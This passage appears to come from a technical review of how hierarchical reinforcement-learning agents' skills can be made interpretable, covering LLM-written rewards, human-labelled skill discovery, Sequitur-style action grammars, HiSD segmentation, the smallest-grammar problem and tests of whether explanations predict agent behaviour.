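The meaning in NEXUS requires a lot of prior knowledge. Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the manual and a description of the available data, and asked it for skills, reward functions and rules. They kept most of the structure it proposed but revised the details. In Seaquest, they removed one of four skills, set the thresholds, reordered the priorities and changed the rewards. For Crafter, a more open-ended game, they wrote the reward functions themselves. NEXUS also assumes that another program has already identified the objects on the screen.

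The revisions show how a generated reward can fail to match the intended behaviour. GPT-4o proposed rewarding the fighting skill whenever the number of enemies fell. The agent would presumably have earned the same reward when a shark swam off the screen as when the submarine shot one. Emunds and colleagues instead rewarded any increase in the score and penalised the loss of a life.

The new reward avoids that mistake, but it no longer refers to enemies. When Emunds and colleagues removed all enemies from the game, agents with the fixed rules still scored over 9,000 points, so the score must also rise for other reasons. A skill named "fight enemies" can therefore earn reward without fighting anything. The name may still describe what the skill usually does, but the reward function more accurately describes what it learned to do. A reader of NEXUS can at least find this discrepancy by comparing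 the name with a line of code, whereas an option trained by the option-critic has no reward function of its own to compare with its label.

Emunds and colleagues warn that generated rewards and rules can be wrong, and they currently rely on people to inspect the code. The readable layer helps people catch these errors, but the reliability of the system's meaning depends on how well they inspect it.

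### Labels supplied during training

Some behaviours, such as a backflip, are easier to recognise than to define in a reward function. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, propose that people label behaviours while the agent is learning them. The agent first tries varied movements without a task. A person then looks at 25-step stretches of its behaviour and either marks each one as irrelevant or assigns it to a category, such as running. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions become part of the agent's reward.

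Every skill has a code, and part of the code specifies the category c that the skill should belong to. The reward for relevance is

r = log ( exp q(c) / Σ exp q(j) )

where q(j) is the network's score for category j, given the current state and action, and the sum covers all categories, including "irrelevant". Suppose the scores are 2 for running, 0 for jumping and 0 for irrelevant. A skill assigned to running gets log(7.39/9.39), or about −0.24. A skill assigned to jumping gets about −2.24 for the same movement, so training pushes it towards movements that look more like jumping. Other terms in the reward encourage exploration and variety.

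This method gives each skill a category before the agent learns it, so nobody has to guess its name afterwards. It also makes better use of people's time than asking which of two behaviours they prefer, at least when there are many categories. Suppose half of all stretches of behaviour are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over 16 categories. A label then identifies a relevant category half the time. In the analysis by Hussonnois and colleagues, a comparison about one chosen category is informative only if the first stretch belongs to it and the second does not, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

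The experiments support this analysis. In one, an agent moved around a circular arena, and the categories were sectors it should travel to. With labels, its skills covered the sectors fairly evenly, even when there were 16, but with preferences, coverage was much worse with four or more sectors. In simulated bodies with legs, the method learned skills such as running forwards and backflipping, which were generally a better starting point for later tasks than the skills from competing methods.

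However, nearly all the human feedback was simulated. A program scored each stretch of behaviour on each of the benchmark's tasks and chose the highest-scoring task as the category. It assigned the stretch to that category with a probability that rose with the score, and otherwise marked it as irrelevant. The later tests on simulated bodies used the same tasks. The results therefore show that an agent can learn categories defined by formulas, but not that people would recognise the skills or agree on their names.

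In one small test, Hussonnois and colleagues labelled 400 stretches in the arena themselves, using four categories, in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated feedback, but 30 per cent of their labels differed from the simulator's. They attribute this partly to paths that came close to a target region without entering it, which people often accepted and the simulator rejected. So even for a category as simple as a region of a map, a formula can differ from what people mean.

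The supplied vocabulary also limits what the agent can discover. If people mark everything they can't name as irrelevant, the agent learns to avoid useful behaviours that nobody anticipated. Hussonnois and colleagues list this as a key limitation, though they consider it desirable when the aim is to keep behaviour in line with what people want. In the test with real labels, they could add new categories up to a maximum. Adding a category helps when a person notices that a behaviour is useful, but not when its usefulness only becomes clear much later.

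How much this matters probably depends on the task. Assigning one room to each option slowed Chunduru and Precup's agent, but supplying the agent with goals in Seaquest improved both the score and the number of rescues.

### Where words carry the meaning and a grammar helps

The agent in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) has both words supplied by people and a grammar. The two have different functions, so the agent is not necessarily evidence that grammars make hierarchies easier to interpret.

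The agent works in two Minecraft rooms with coloured blocks. Each task is a two-word instruction that pairs a verb (find, get, put or stack) with one of six colours. The agent learns the verbs in stages. At each stage, its policy can give an instruction to the previous stage's policy or take a primitive action. To carry out "stack blue", for example, it may give the instructions "get blue", "find blue" and "put blue". Because the agent can use an earlier skill only by giving its instruction, a person can read the instructions as a plan.

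Shu and colleagues call the other part a stochastic temporal grammar. It records how often one choice followed another in successful runs, where a choice consists of an instruction and whether the agent followed it or acted directly. Unlike Lange and Faisal's grammars, it doesn't build longer units from shorter ones. It only adjusts the probabilities of the next choice:

new probability of g ∝ π(g) × ρ(g)

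Here π(g) is the policy's probability for instruction g in the current state, and ρ(g) is the grammar's probability for g after the previous choice. Suppose the policy's probabilities are 0.6 for "get blue" and 0.4 for "put blue", while the grammar's are 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so after rescaling, the agent chooses "put blue" with a probability of about 0.73.

The grammar made learning faster. In the first stage after "find", the version without the grammar also learned the tasks within 22,000 episodes, but took longer on the skills it already had. But the instructions would be just as readable without the grammar. "Find blue" means something because Shu and colleagues gave a reward for reaching the front of a blue block, and the grammar doesn't affect which primitive actions the agent chooses.

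One experiment suggests that the words are accurate. Shu and colleagues trained agents to get a block when it was the only one in the room, then added blocks of other colours. The hierarchical agent still got the right block 94 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for an agent without a hierarchy. The hierarchical agent had apparently learned to include the correct colour in its instruction to the earlier policy to find a block.

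The words were less reliable as predictions in an unfamiliar place. When Shu and colleagues removed the wall between the rooms, the success rate for "find" dropped from 99.5 to 72.3 per cent, though the instruction still correctly described what the skill was for.

According to the abstract, the agent can always describe its choices in terms people understand. This holds best when the agent gives an instruction. When it acts directly, the plan shows an action such as "turn left" without a reason. The evidence of interpretability consists of example plans, though these do show something useful. In one, the agent gives the instruction "find" twice in a row because the first attempt failed.

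### Naming rules after discovery

Advocates of grammars can answer that a compression program can find the units first, and a person or a language model can name them afterwards. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LILO* on computer programs that edit text, answer questions about scenes and draw pictures, rather than on records of an agent's actions.

The compression program Stitch looks for fragments that would shorten the whole collection of programs if each became a routine. Unlike Sequitur's rules, these routines can contain blanks to fill in. One fragment in the text-editing programs meant "a or e or i or o or u", and Stitch labeled it fn_42. A language model then received the fragment, examples of its use, and English descriptions of the tasks, and named it vowel_regex. The model could build on this name when naming later routines, such as one for replacing consonants.

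The experiments also tested the routines without names. A language model working alone solved an average of 76 per cent of the text-editing tasks. Adding unnamed routines from Stitch lowered this to 53 per cent, and giving the routines names and descriptions brought it back up to 63 per cent. In the drawing tasks, the unnamed routines reduced the model's success from 32 to 21 per cent, and adding names made no difference. The complete system, which also searched systematically through possible programs, did best on average in all three areas.

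These tests used a language model as the reader, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Still, they support the third position more than the claim that compression makes structure readable. Compression alone made the programs shorter but harder for the model to use, and adding names recovered less than half of the lost performance in text editing. The names also drew on the task descriptions, so part of their meaning came from outside the compressed code.

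Some of the names were poor or wrong. The language model named two polygon-drawing routines for how they move and rotate, rather than for what they draw. It also described one of them as doubling a length that was constant. Grand and colleagues explain that the model names routines one after another and sometimes repeats a statement that was true only of an earlier one. A programmer could catch this mistake by reading the code. A mistaken name for one of Yunis and colleagues' robot skills would be harder to catch, because the skill is a list of ten cluster numbers.

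*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) adapted the approach to simulated robots. A language model writes programs from users' requests, using five basic functions such as "move to object" and "grasp object". Stitch finds repeated sequences in the accepted programs, and another language model names them, with the requests as context. The names include hand_object_to_user and place_object_on_plate. These are much clearer than bafbcd, but unlike Lange and Faisal's method, this one starts with functions that refer to objects, and people say in their requests what the sequences are for. Woods and Seifi also had to discard many of Stitch's best-ranked routines because they weren't valid sequences of robot actions.

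The new routines roughly halved the length of programs for some complicated requests. But for requests about spatial relations, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, success fell from 76 to 40 per cent when Woods and Seifi added the routines to the system that checked and revised its programs. A study with 12 users compared the full system with one that lacked both the routines and the checking, so it can't show whether the names helped.

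*REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) compared words and movements more directly by applying compression to both in 200 recordings of robot tasks. It found three reusable patterns in the language describing the tasks. The most useful, "pick up X, place in basket", accounted for 55 per cent of the saving. It found none in the movements at any of five thresholds for how much a pattern had to save, even after the researchers aligned similar movements that differed in timing.

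This result is striking but narrow support for the third position. The language pattern matches a template that the tasks share, so compression recovered a structure that people had put there. Yunis and colleagues extracted skills from robot movements, but byte-pair encoding doesn't require each merge to shorten the data enough to justify adding a rule. So movements may contain repetitions that help an agent but don't meet a stricter standard of compression.

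Naming a unit after it is discovered works best when the unit already matches something people would name. In the five-disk Towers of Hanoi, "move three disks from A to C" accurately names G-Lexis's bafbcdb in all three places where it occurs. Sequitur's bafbcd stops one move short, so the same name would be wrong every time. A language model could describe those six moves correctly, but the unit would still lack the seventh move that completes the transfer.

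## Whether compression finds the sub-tasks people recognise

In the Towers of Hanoi, G-Lexis found only units that people would recognise as sub-tasks, while most of the units Sequitur found were not recognisable in this way. The puzzle has six possible moves and a known solution, so it is a poor guide to messier behaviour. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) ran the closest available test on such behaviour in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. Their method, HiSD, applies Sequitur to recordings of two video games, and they compared its results with reference labels and with two neural methods.

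HiSD's grammar should be easier to read than Lange and Faisal's because its terminals are skills, such as collecting wood, instead of single moves. A symbol can therefore stand for a change in the world. But a separate program, not Sequitur, has to pick these skills out of the images first.

### From video to a parse tree

The first stage is segmentation, which divides each recording into stretches and assigns each stretch to one skill. HiSD uses optimal transport, a technique named after the problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Here the frames of the recording take the place of the goods, and the skills take the place of the shops. The program looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

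Σ C(t, k) Γ(t, k) + α R + λ D

C(t, k) measures how different frame t looks from a typical image of skill k, and Γ(t, k) is the share of the frame assigned to that skill. R penalises giving different skills to frames close together in time. D penalises using the skills in proportions far from a target, usually equal use. At the end, each frame receives the skill with the largest share.

Suppose one frame in the middle of chopping a tree looks slightly more like collecting stone, so the appearance penalty is 0.4 for stone and 0.5 for wood. The program would choose stone on appearance alone, but switching to stone and back increases the penalty for disagreeing with the neighbouring frames. If that increase is more than 0.1, the program keeps the frame labelled as wood.

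The second stage replaces each run of frames that share a skill with one symbol, so long and short spells of chopping look the same. HiSD then joins all the episodes into one sequence, with a marker between them, and runs Sequitur on it. Harvey and colleagues modified Sequitur so that no rule can contain the marker, which prevents a rule from combining the end of one episode with the start of the next. The finished grammar gives each episode a parse tree.

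Harvey and colleagues used 500 recordings for each task in two games, Minecraft and Craftax. Craftax is a simpler game seen from above, in which the player also gathers materials and makes tools. In Craftax, a planning program played efficiently and finished most tasks in 15 to 33 steps on average. In Minecraft, a neural network from OpenAI wandered and repeated itself, and its episodes averaged 786 steps.

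The neural rivals were CompILE and OMPN, which both learn by predicting the agent's actions. CompILE divides a recording into segments and gives each segment a code. OMPN has a memory with several levels, in which the higher levels change less often than the lower ones, and the pattern of changes yields a tree. Both received help that HiSD did not:

- the agent's actions,
- the correct order of the sub-tasks,
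- the number of segments in each recording (CompILE) or the depth of the hierarchy (OMPN).

All three methods received K, the maximum number of skills.

### How well the segments match the labels

A program created the reference labels by detecting events in the games, such as a new item in the player's inventory, and labelling each stretch of the recording accordingly. Harvey and colleagues scored the methods by intersection over union. For each skill, this is the number of frames that both the method and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the reference assigns frames 1 to 10 to wood and a method assigns frames 4 to 12, they share 7 frames out of 12, or 58 per cent. The table gives averages over all skills and five training runs.

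| Task | Kinds of skill | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 2 | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 5 | 66% | 30% | 45% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 5 | 59% | 27% | 32% |
| Craftax, six different goals | 5 | 62% | 49% | 56% |
| Minecraft, grouped labels | 14 | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Minecraft, all labels | 44 | 31% | 14% | 6% |

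The neural methods did better on the simplest task and worse on all the others, though some of the gaps are uncertain. For the stone pickaxe in a fixed order, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at ±15 points for HiSD and ±18 for CompILE. In Minecraft the intervals are narrow and HiSD is clearly ahead.

The ranking also depends on the measure. When Harvey and colleagues matched skills to all 44 Minecraft labels separately in each episode, OMPN assigned 54 per cent of frames correctly and HiSD only 38 per cent. They preferred to measure intersection over union because a method can get most frames right by recognising only the most common skills. That is a good reason, since a reader also needs to know about the rare skills.

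The methods number their skills instead of naming them, so each skill has to be matched to a label such as "collect wood". The table averages two scores, one that allows a different match in every episode and one that requires the same match throughout. The stricter score is more relevant because a reader who has learned what skill 3 means wants it to mean the same next time. By that score, HiSD reached 33 per cent in Minecraft with grouped labels and 12 per cent with all labels. The other methods scored 8 per cent or less.

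HiSD was also less unsupervised than its description suggests, because Harvey and colleagues gave it the true number of skills, which they could work out from the rules of the game. In an appendix, they tried other numbers, with one run each. For the stone pickaxe in a fixed order, the overlap was 78 per cent with the correct five skills, 40 per cent with four, 47 per cent with six and 76 per cent with seven. They describe the method as robust to overestimates, but the result for six skills doesn't fit that description.

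In Minecraft, moreover, HiSD worked from lists of numbers that a network called MineCLIP had produced from the images. Other researchers had trained MineCLIP on video paired with text. Harvey and colleagues conclude that visual similarity and continuity in time are enough to recover meaningful structure. The Craftax results support this, because the image features there came from a purely statistical method, but in Minecraft people's words had already helped to determine which images counted as similar.

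None of these scores measures the grammar, because Sequitur starts only after the segmentation is finished and can't change it. The overlap scores show that one way of finding skills in images can beat two others. Harvey and colleagues point out that any of these segmenters could supply the symbols for a grammar.

### Trees compared with Sequitur's own

The relevant results for the grammar are its trees, which CompILE doesn't produce. Harvey and colleagues counted how many different trees each method produced for the 500 episodes of a task, since a reader can learn one recurring structure more easily than hundreds. They also counted the nodes in each tree.

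| Task | Different trees: reference | HiSD | OMPN | Average nodes: reference | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone | 9 | 9 | 499 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 7 | 47 | 500 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Craftax, six different goals | 5 | 13 | 391 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Minecraft, grouped labels | 151 | 500 | 500 | 21 | 84 | 113 |
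| Minecraft, all labels | 293 | 500 | 500 | 23 | 283 | 113 |

In Craftax, HiSD's trees were much more consistent than OMPN's. In Minecraft, HiSD gave every episode a different tree, and with all labels its trees were two and a half times as large as OMPN's. Harvey and colleagues summarise the results as "generally resulting in smaller, more interpretable trees", but a tree of 283 nodes is too large to take in at a glance.

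The reference trees came from running HiSD's modified Sequitur on the reference labels. HiSD would therefore get a perfect score for a perfect segmentation, even if the trees looked strange to people, and a method that built more sensible trees in some other way would lose points. OMPN's trees also contain nodes for walking. The maps were random, so the routes differed between episodes, which probably produced different trees even when the sub-tasks came in the same order. HiSD avoids some of this variation by ignoring how long each skill lasts.

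Such a tree may give a reader little information. The reference for the stone pickaxe in a fixed order, for example, has only a root, a single node below it, and a flat list of seven skill segments. A person would probably divide the job in two, first making a wooden pickaxe and then using it to get stone for a better one. Sequitur can't find this division because the two halves always occur together, so one rule covers the entire episode.

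Two methods can also produce the same number of trees without producing the same trees. Harvey and colleagues say that HiSD matched the reference exactly on the wood and stone task, because both had nine trees. But HiSD's trees were smaller on average, so at least some episodes must have had a different tree from the reference. It is also unclear why there are nine reference trees, since two pieces of wood and two of stone can come in only six orders. Either some episodes contained something extra, or Sequitur divided the same order in more than one way.

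The labels are reasonable, but they reflect the researchers' choices. Anyone can check whether an event such as "wood enters the inventory" has happened, and most people would accept collecting wood as a sub-task. Harvey and colleagues describe the labels "not as universal truths, but as algorithmic annotations". For the grouped version of Minecraft, they merged similar labels, so that clay and gravel count as stone and vines count as leaves. This alone reduced the reference from 293 trees to 151 for the same recordings. The choice of labels therefore affects how consistent the task looks.

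To isolate the effect of the grammar, an experiment would have to run Sequitur on CompILE's segments or build trees from HiSD's segments by another method. The only comparison that changed the grammar alone measured how well agents learned. Harvey and colleagues gave new agents either HiSD's skills or the skills plus the sequences from its trees, and the agents with the sequences learned to make a wooden pickaxe faster. In an appendix, however, when they used only 200 recordings to teach each skill, agents with the skills alone earned an average reward of 0.84 out of 1, while those that also had the sequences earned 0.11. With all 500 recordings, both earned 0.97. They suggest that small errors in each skill add up when an agent runs several skills in a row.

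No outside readers judged the trees, but Harvey and colleagues comment on examples in the appendices. They call one HiSD tree more interpretable than OMPN's, even though the HiSD tree includes a skill that never took place. For the stone pickaxe task with a fixed order, they prefer HiSD's tree to the flat reference because it is "more informative" and shows alternative orders of the sub-tasks. But the order never varied in that task, so the alternative orders, and the extra levels they created, must have come from segmentation mistakes.

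### How one mistake changes the other trees

For example, suppose three recordings each contain the same four segments: wood, table, wood, pickaxe. Sequitur makes one rule for the whole sequence. Now suppose the segmenter makes one mistake in the second recording, labelling a few frames "stone" when the agent only walked past a rock. The brackets in the table show how Sequitur then divides the other two recordings, which contain no mistakes.

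| Second recording | Division of the two correct recordings |
|---|---|
| wood, table, wood, pickaxe | (wood, table, wood, pickaxe) |
| wood, table, **stone**, wood, pickaxe | (wood, table) (wood, pickaxe) |
| wood, **stone**, table, wood, pickaxe | wood (table, wood, pickaxe) |

The divisions in the second and third rows are due only to where the false "stone" appeared. The one in the second row looks meaningful, as if the agent first collected wood for the table and then for the pickaxe, while the one in the third row looks arbitrary.

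Sequitur is deterministic and recognises only exact repetitions, so it treats nearly identical sequences as unrelated. Harvey and colleagues call this the more fundamental limitation of their method, and suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic context-free grammar or a fragment grammar.

In a probabilistic context-free grammar, one symbol can have several rules, each with its own probability. The symbol for making a pickaxe could produce the usual four segments with probability 0.9 and the version that includes stone with probability 0.1. Both versions would then count as the same sub-task. The probabilities can also help correct the segmentation. Suppose the images alone give the version with stone a probability of 0.55 and the version without it 0.45. Multiplying by the grammar's probabilities gives 0.055 and 0.405. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the version without stone has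 a probability of 0.88.

*Activity Grammars for Temporal Action Segmentation* (2023) uses a grammar in this way. A neural network estimates the probability of each action in every frame of a video, and a parser finds a reliable sequence that fits a grammar learned from earlier sequences. The paper reports better performance and interpretability on two standard collections of cooking videos. But a grammar can also overrule an accurate segmentation, so the tidier tree would be wrong if the agent really did stop to collect stone.

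Fragment grammars, which O'Donnell, Tenenbaum and Goodman proposed in 2009, can also store a unit with a gap in it, such as "wood, table, something, pickaxe". The program compares how well the record is explained by storing the whole phrase, storing it with a gap, and building it from its parts each time.

Language researchers met the same problem long before HiSD. Siyari and Gallé (2016), in *The Generalized Smallest Grammar Problem*, report that attempts to find sentence structure by looking for the shortest grammar were either absent from the literature or had failed. They blame the restriction to straight-line grammars, which can't generalise. They also quote Eyraud's conclusion that a phrase's frequency doesn't show whether it is a constituent, a part of a sentence that functions as a unit. For example, "of the" is very common in English but isn't a constituent.

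Siyari and Gallé therefore allowed rules with a gap. From "Alice was getting very tired" and "Alice will be very tired", their program makes a rule "Alice … very tired" and a list of what can fill the gap. It still has to record which filler belongs in each place, so such a rule saves less than an exact repetition. For n occurrences, the savings in symbols are

exact phrase of length L: (L − 1)(n − 1) − 2

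phrase with a gap and F fixed symbols: (F − 1)(n − 1) − 5

By this count, a rule for "wood, table, wood, pickaxe" makes the grammar smaller once the sequence occurs twice. A rule for "wood, table, something, pickaxe", which has three fixed symbols, does so only once the pattern occurs four times. Compression alone therefore favours rules without gaps, which are brittle. Siyari and Gallé got larger grammars when they looked for gaps from the start, and slightly smaller ones when they added gaps to a finished grammar. They report that the resulting rules matched the sentence structure of annotated English much better.

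However, their gaps have a fixed length, so such a rule would tolerate a mislabelled segment but not the extra segment in the pickaxe example.

### Many grammars of the same length

Even a record without mistakes may not have a single best grammar. Sequitur and G-Lexis aren't guaranteed to find the shortest one, and *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Chen, 2026) proves that finding it is NP-complete even for sequences that use only two distinct symbols. Chen's exact algorithms improve on earlier ones, but their worst-case running time grows almost exponentially with the length of the sequence.

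Two different grammars can easily be equally long. Chen observes that a two-symbol rule used twice saves nothing, because the two references and the two symbols in the rule take up as much space as the four symbols they replace.

Two of the four rules that Sequitur found in the five-disk Towers of Hanoi, G (which stands for bc) and H (ec), are of this kind. Deleting either or both leaves the total at 21 symbols. So the same solution can have two, three or four units, depending on how the algorithm treats ties, and a reader can't tell from the length of the grammar whether ec is a real step.

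*The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing* (Carrascosa, Coste and colleagues, 2011) proves that the number of shortest grammars for a sequence can grow exponentially with its length. In one example, the sequence *aba* repeats k times and the available units are *ab* and *ba*. Each *aba* can be split as *a* followed by *ba* or as *ab* followed by *a*, which gives 2ᵏ grammars of the same length, or 1,024 for ten repetitions.

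They then took two literary texts and a DNA sequence, fixed the best set of units they could find for each, and counted the equally short grammars that could be written with those units. To compare two grammars, they bracketed the stretch of text that each unit covers and measured how far the brackets agreed.

| Sequence | Length in symbols | Equally short grammars | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
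| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 152,089 | 8 × 10⁹³⁶ | 78% |
| *As You Like It* | 125,179 | 7 × 10⁹⁶⁸ | 81% |
| Human DNA | 38,770 | 2 × 10⁴⁹⁷ | 66% |

There are enormous numbers of grammars, but agreement among them is quite high, and most of the differences concern short units. When Carrascosa and colleagues ignored units of up to six letters in the play, agreement rose to 97 per cent, although only 8 per cent of the brackets were longer than that. At the top level of the tree, 89 per cent of the positions in *Alice* had the same parse in every grammar. The researchers conclude that it may be naive to expect a single correct hierarchy, but that the grammars probably share an informative core.

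These figures may overstate the agreement, because all the grammars for a text used the same set of units. Carrascosa and colleagues also proved that two shortest grammars can have no units in common except the whole sequence. For agents, the measurements suggest trusting long units more than short ones, which is awkward for macro-actions, since those from the five-disk Towers of Hanoi are two to seven moves long. But nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on agents' records, which may give different results from literary texts.

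### How people divide a task

Even if many grammars are equally short, people might agree on one of them. Advocates often assume that people organise behaviour by compressing it. Boussif and colleagues, for example, compare their method to "chunking" in psychology, where people remember small items as parts of larger ones to reduce the load on working memory. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) tested how well compression predicts how people divide a task.

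Correa and colleagues asked people to write their plans as programs, which showed how each person had divided a task. Normally, researchers have to guess this from pauses or errors. The study used Lightbot, a game in which players program a robot to light all the blue squares on a grid. The five instructions are walk, jump, turn left, turn right and activate light. Participants could also group instructions into up to four subroutines and call each one as often as they liked. Of the 193 people who completed the study's ten tasks, Correa and colleagues analysed the 171 who had taken no more than three college programming courses.

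In one task, a common solution made the robot take 18 actions. It used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, activate light" three times, which reduced the program to 13 instructions (6 single actions, 3 calls and the 4 instructions in the subroutine). Another program, which used its subroutine only twice, was just as short and needed fewer actions, but fewer people wrote it.

Correa and colleagues compared several models of how people choose. In the compression model, a program becomes less likely with each additional instruction. In the step model, it becomes less likely with each additional action by the robot. A third model adds a preference for reuse. When a program calls a subroutine, the probability that it calls one it has already used is

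n(k) / (n + α)

where n is the number of calls so far and n(k) is how many of them went to subroutine k. The probability of making a new subroutine is α / (n + α). With α at 1, after three calls to the same subroutine, the next call goes to it again with a probability of three quarters.

The table compares the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how poorly a model predicts the data and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better.

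| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43,419 |
| Compression | 33,582 |
| Steps | 31,769 |
| Compression and steps | 30,549 |
| Reuse | 26,987 |
| Reuse and steps | 25,680 |

Compression predicts people's programs much better than chance, but worse than counting the robot's steps, and far worse than the preference for reuse. It did worse than both even though participants earned a bonus of up to 40 cents per task for short programs, which should have favoured compression. In some tasks, the program that many people wrote was longer than one that few people wrote.

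The best model, which Correa and colleagues call "grammar induction", is still a kind of grammar. It is based on adaptor grammars, in which a rule becomes more likely each time it is used. Their results therefore support the idea that people plan with something like a grammar, but not that they use the shortest one.

In the most common program for one of their tasks, people called a single subroutine three times, twice immediately after the instruction "turn left". Fewer people put "turn left" and the call into a second subroutine, although this gives a program of the same length, the tie that Chen describes. Sequitur could never produce the more common version, because it doesn't allow the same pair of symbols to appear twice. On this evidence, Sequitur tends to create more levels than people want. Lange's k-Sequitur would avoid creating this extra rule if set to require at least three repetitions.

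The experiment is limited evidence about how people read an agent's behaviour, because participants wrote plans for new tasks instead of interpreting someone else's, and their subroutines were fixed sequences, like macro-actions. Correa and colleagues also acknowledge that making subroutines visible in the interface may have encouraged people to reuse them more than they would in everyday planning.

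Before fitting the models, they also removed subroutines that the participant had called only once and put the instructions back where the call had been. This changed 28 per cent of the 1,668 programs. Without this change, the ranking by type of model was the same, but the fitted value of α in the reuse model rose from about 4 to 68, which means a much stronger tendency to create new subroutines. Calling a subroutine only once makes a program one instruction longer, which costs the participant money. Some of these subroutines may have been left over from earlier attempts, and others may mark a part of the task that the person thought of as a separate step.

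Compression can't produce a unit for a sequence that occurs only once, because defining it always makes the description longer. In the five-disk Towers of Hanoi, the two largest sub-tasks are the 15-move transfers of four disks. These transfers use different poles, so each one's sequence of letters occurs only once, and neither Sequitur nor G-Lexis can make a rule for either.

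## Whether the grammar describes what the agent does

The grammar that Sequitur infers from a record expands back into exactly that record, so it always matches what the agent did. But it may not predict what the agent will do next or reflect how the agent chose its moves. Lange and Faisal's experiments barely tested this, because their agents finished every macro-action they started. Later in 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues applied action grammars to Atari games, where some macro-actions lasted over 100 moves and the agent could stop them early.

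### Action grammars in Atari games

Their method, Action Grammar Reinforcement Learning (AG-RL), alternates between playing and inferring a grammar. The agent normally makes some random moves to explore, but it occasionally plays an episode without them, and the program stores these episodes separately. After a fixed number of steps, training pauses and the program runs a version of Sequitur on the actions from the best of the stored episodes. This version makes a rule only if the rule reduces the information needed to encode the sequence. Each rule becomes a macro-action, and the agent's neural network gets a new output for it, which starts with the same weights as the output for the macro-action's first move. Play then resumes.

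Christodoulou and colleagues added this loop to two standard learning algorithms. With double deep Q-learning, the agents with a grammar outscored those without one in all 8 games tested, by a median of 31 per cent. With soft actor-critic, they did so in 19 of 20 games, by a median of 96 per cent. In 17 games they also beat Rainbow, then the leading agent of its type for learning from little experience. Training was short, at 350,000 steps for the first algorithm and 100,000 for the second. The scores therefore measure how quickly the agents learned, not how readable their macro-actions are.

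Some of the gains may also have little to do with whether the macro-actions match sub-tasks. The largest gain was in Enduro, where the average score rose from 0.8 to 30.1. Christodoulou and colleagues suspect that long macro-actions helped there by taking the agent to more varied places, which a long sequence could do without matching any sub-task.

In the game Qbert, the grammar didn't help without a technique called hindsight action replay. When the agent plays a macro-action, this technique also stores the moves as if the agent had chosen them one at a time. When a series of moves happens to match a macro-action, it also stores them as a use of that macro-action. Suppose c stands for "a b a b" and the agent chooses a, c, a, b. The agent makes the seven moves a a b a b a b, and its memory holds nine experiences: seven single moves and two uses of c, although the agent chose c only once.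 The extra experiences speed up learning, but they also blur Harnad's distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it.

The grammar can also become outdated. The agents first inferred one after about 75,000 steps in the 350,000-step runs, or about 30,000 in the 100,000-step runs, and then continued learning, so the first grammar reflects only their early behavior.

### Testing the meaning of a macro-action

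Christodoulou and colleagues print one macro-action, from the shooting game Beam Rider:

```
8888111188881111
```

The digit 1 stands for shooting and 8 for moving down and to the right, so the agent moves while shooting. They write that the macro-action "seems particularly useful" because the player has to shoot enemies and avoid being hit.

With the key to the digits, anyone can see that the agent moves four times, shoots four times and then repeats both. The string is more accurate than the gloss here because it shows that moving and shooting alternate. The gloss adds a purpose, but the string can't confirm it because it doesn't include enemies. The scores don't settle the matter either, since with soft actor-critic the average in Beam Rider rose only from 432 to 463, and the standard deviation across the five runs with a grammar was 219.

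If the gloss is a claim about the sequence's effects, an experimenter could test it by running the sequence and a shuffled version of its eight moves and eight shots from several hundred saved positions, then comparing enemies hit and lives lost. If the shuffled version did just as well, the pattern in the string would not matter. If the gloss is instead a claim about why the agent chooses the sequence, the experimenter has to change the game, for example by removing the enemies or placing one to the lower right of the ship, and see whether the agent chooses the sequence less often.

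In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested verbal explanations by changing the game. They trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One agent, for example, lost reward for attacking monsters. Explanation systems then answered questions about the agents in 41 situations. A language model turned each answer into five predictions of what the agent would do if the situation changed in a specific way. The researchers made the changes, ran the agent, and counted the correct predictions.

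| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model, claims not systematically tested | 14–18% | 0.96–0.99 |
| Language model, claims tested on the agent first | 46% | 0.97 |

Asking a language model to reflect on its own explanation left the score at 18 per cent. The improvement came from testing individual claims on the agent and removing those that failed. Kim and colleagues warn that the score isn't the share of true statements, because each explanation produces its own predictions and some are easier to get right than others. Even so, an explanation's fluency was clearly no guide to its accuracy. The Beam Rider interpretation is plausible, but Christodoulou and colleagues don't report testing it.

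### When the agent breaks off a macro-action

Even an accurate gloss describes the whole sequence, and the agent may stop long before the end. A fixed sequence can't adapt to what happens on the screen, so Christodoulou and colleagues added a rule called Abandon Ship. At every step of a macro-action, the agent compares the estimated value of the move it is about to make, q_m, with that of the best single move, q_highest:

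d = 1 − exp(q_m) / exp(q_highest)

If the planned move is also the best one, d is 0. The worse it is by comparison, the closer d gets to 1. The agent keeps a moving average of d and a moving standard deviation, and it abandons the macro-action if

d > average + z × standard deviation

The researchers set z to 1 for double deep Q-learning and 2 for soft actor-critic, after trying a few values in Qbert.

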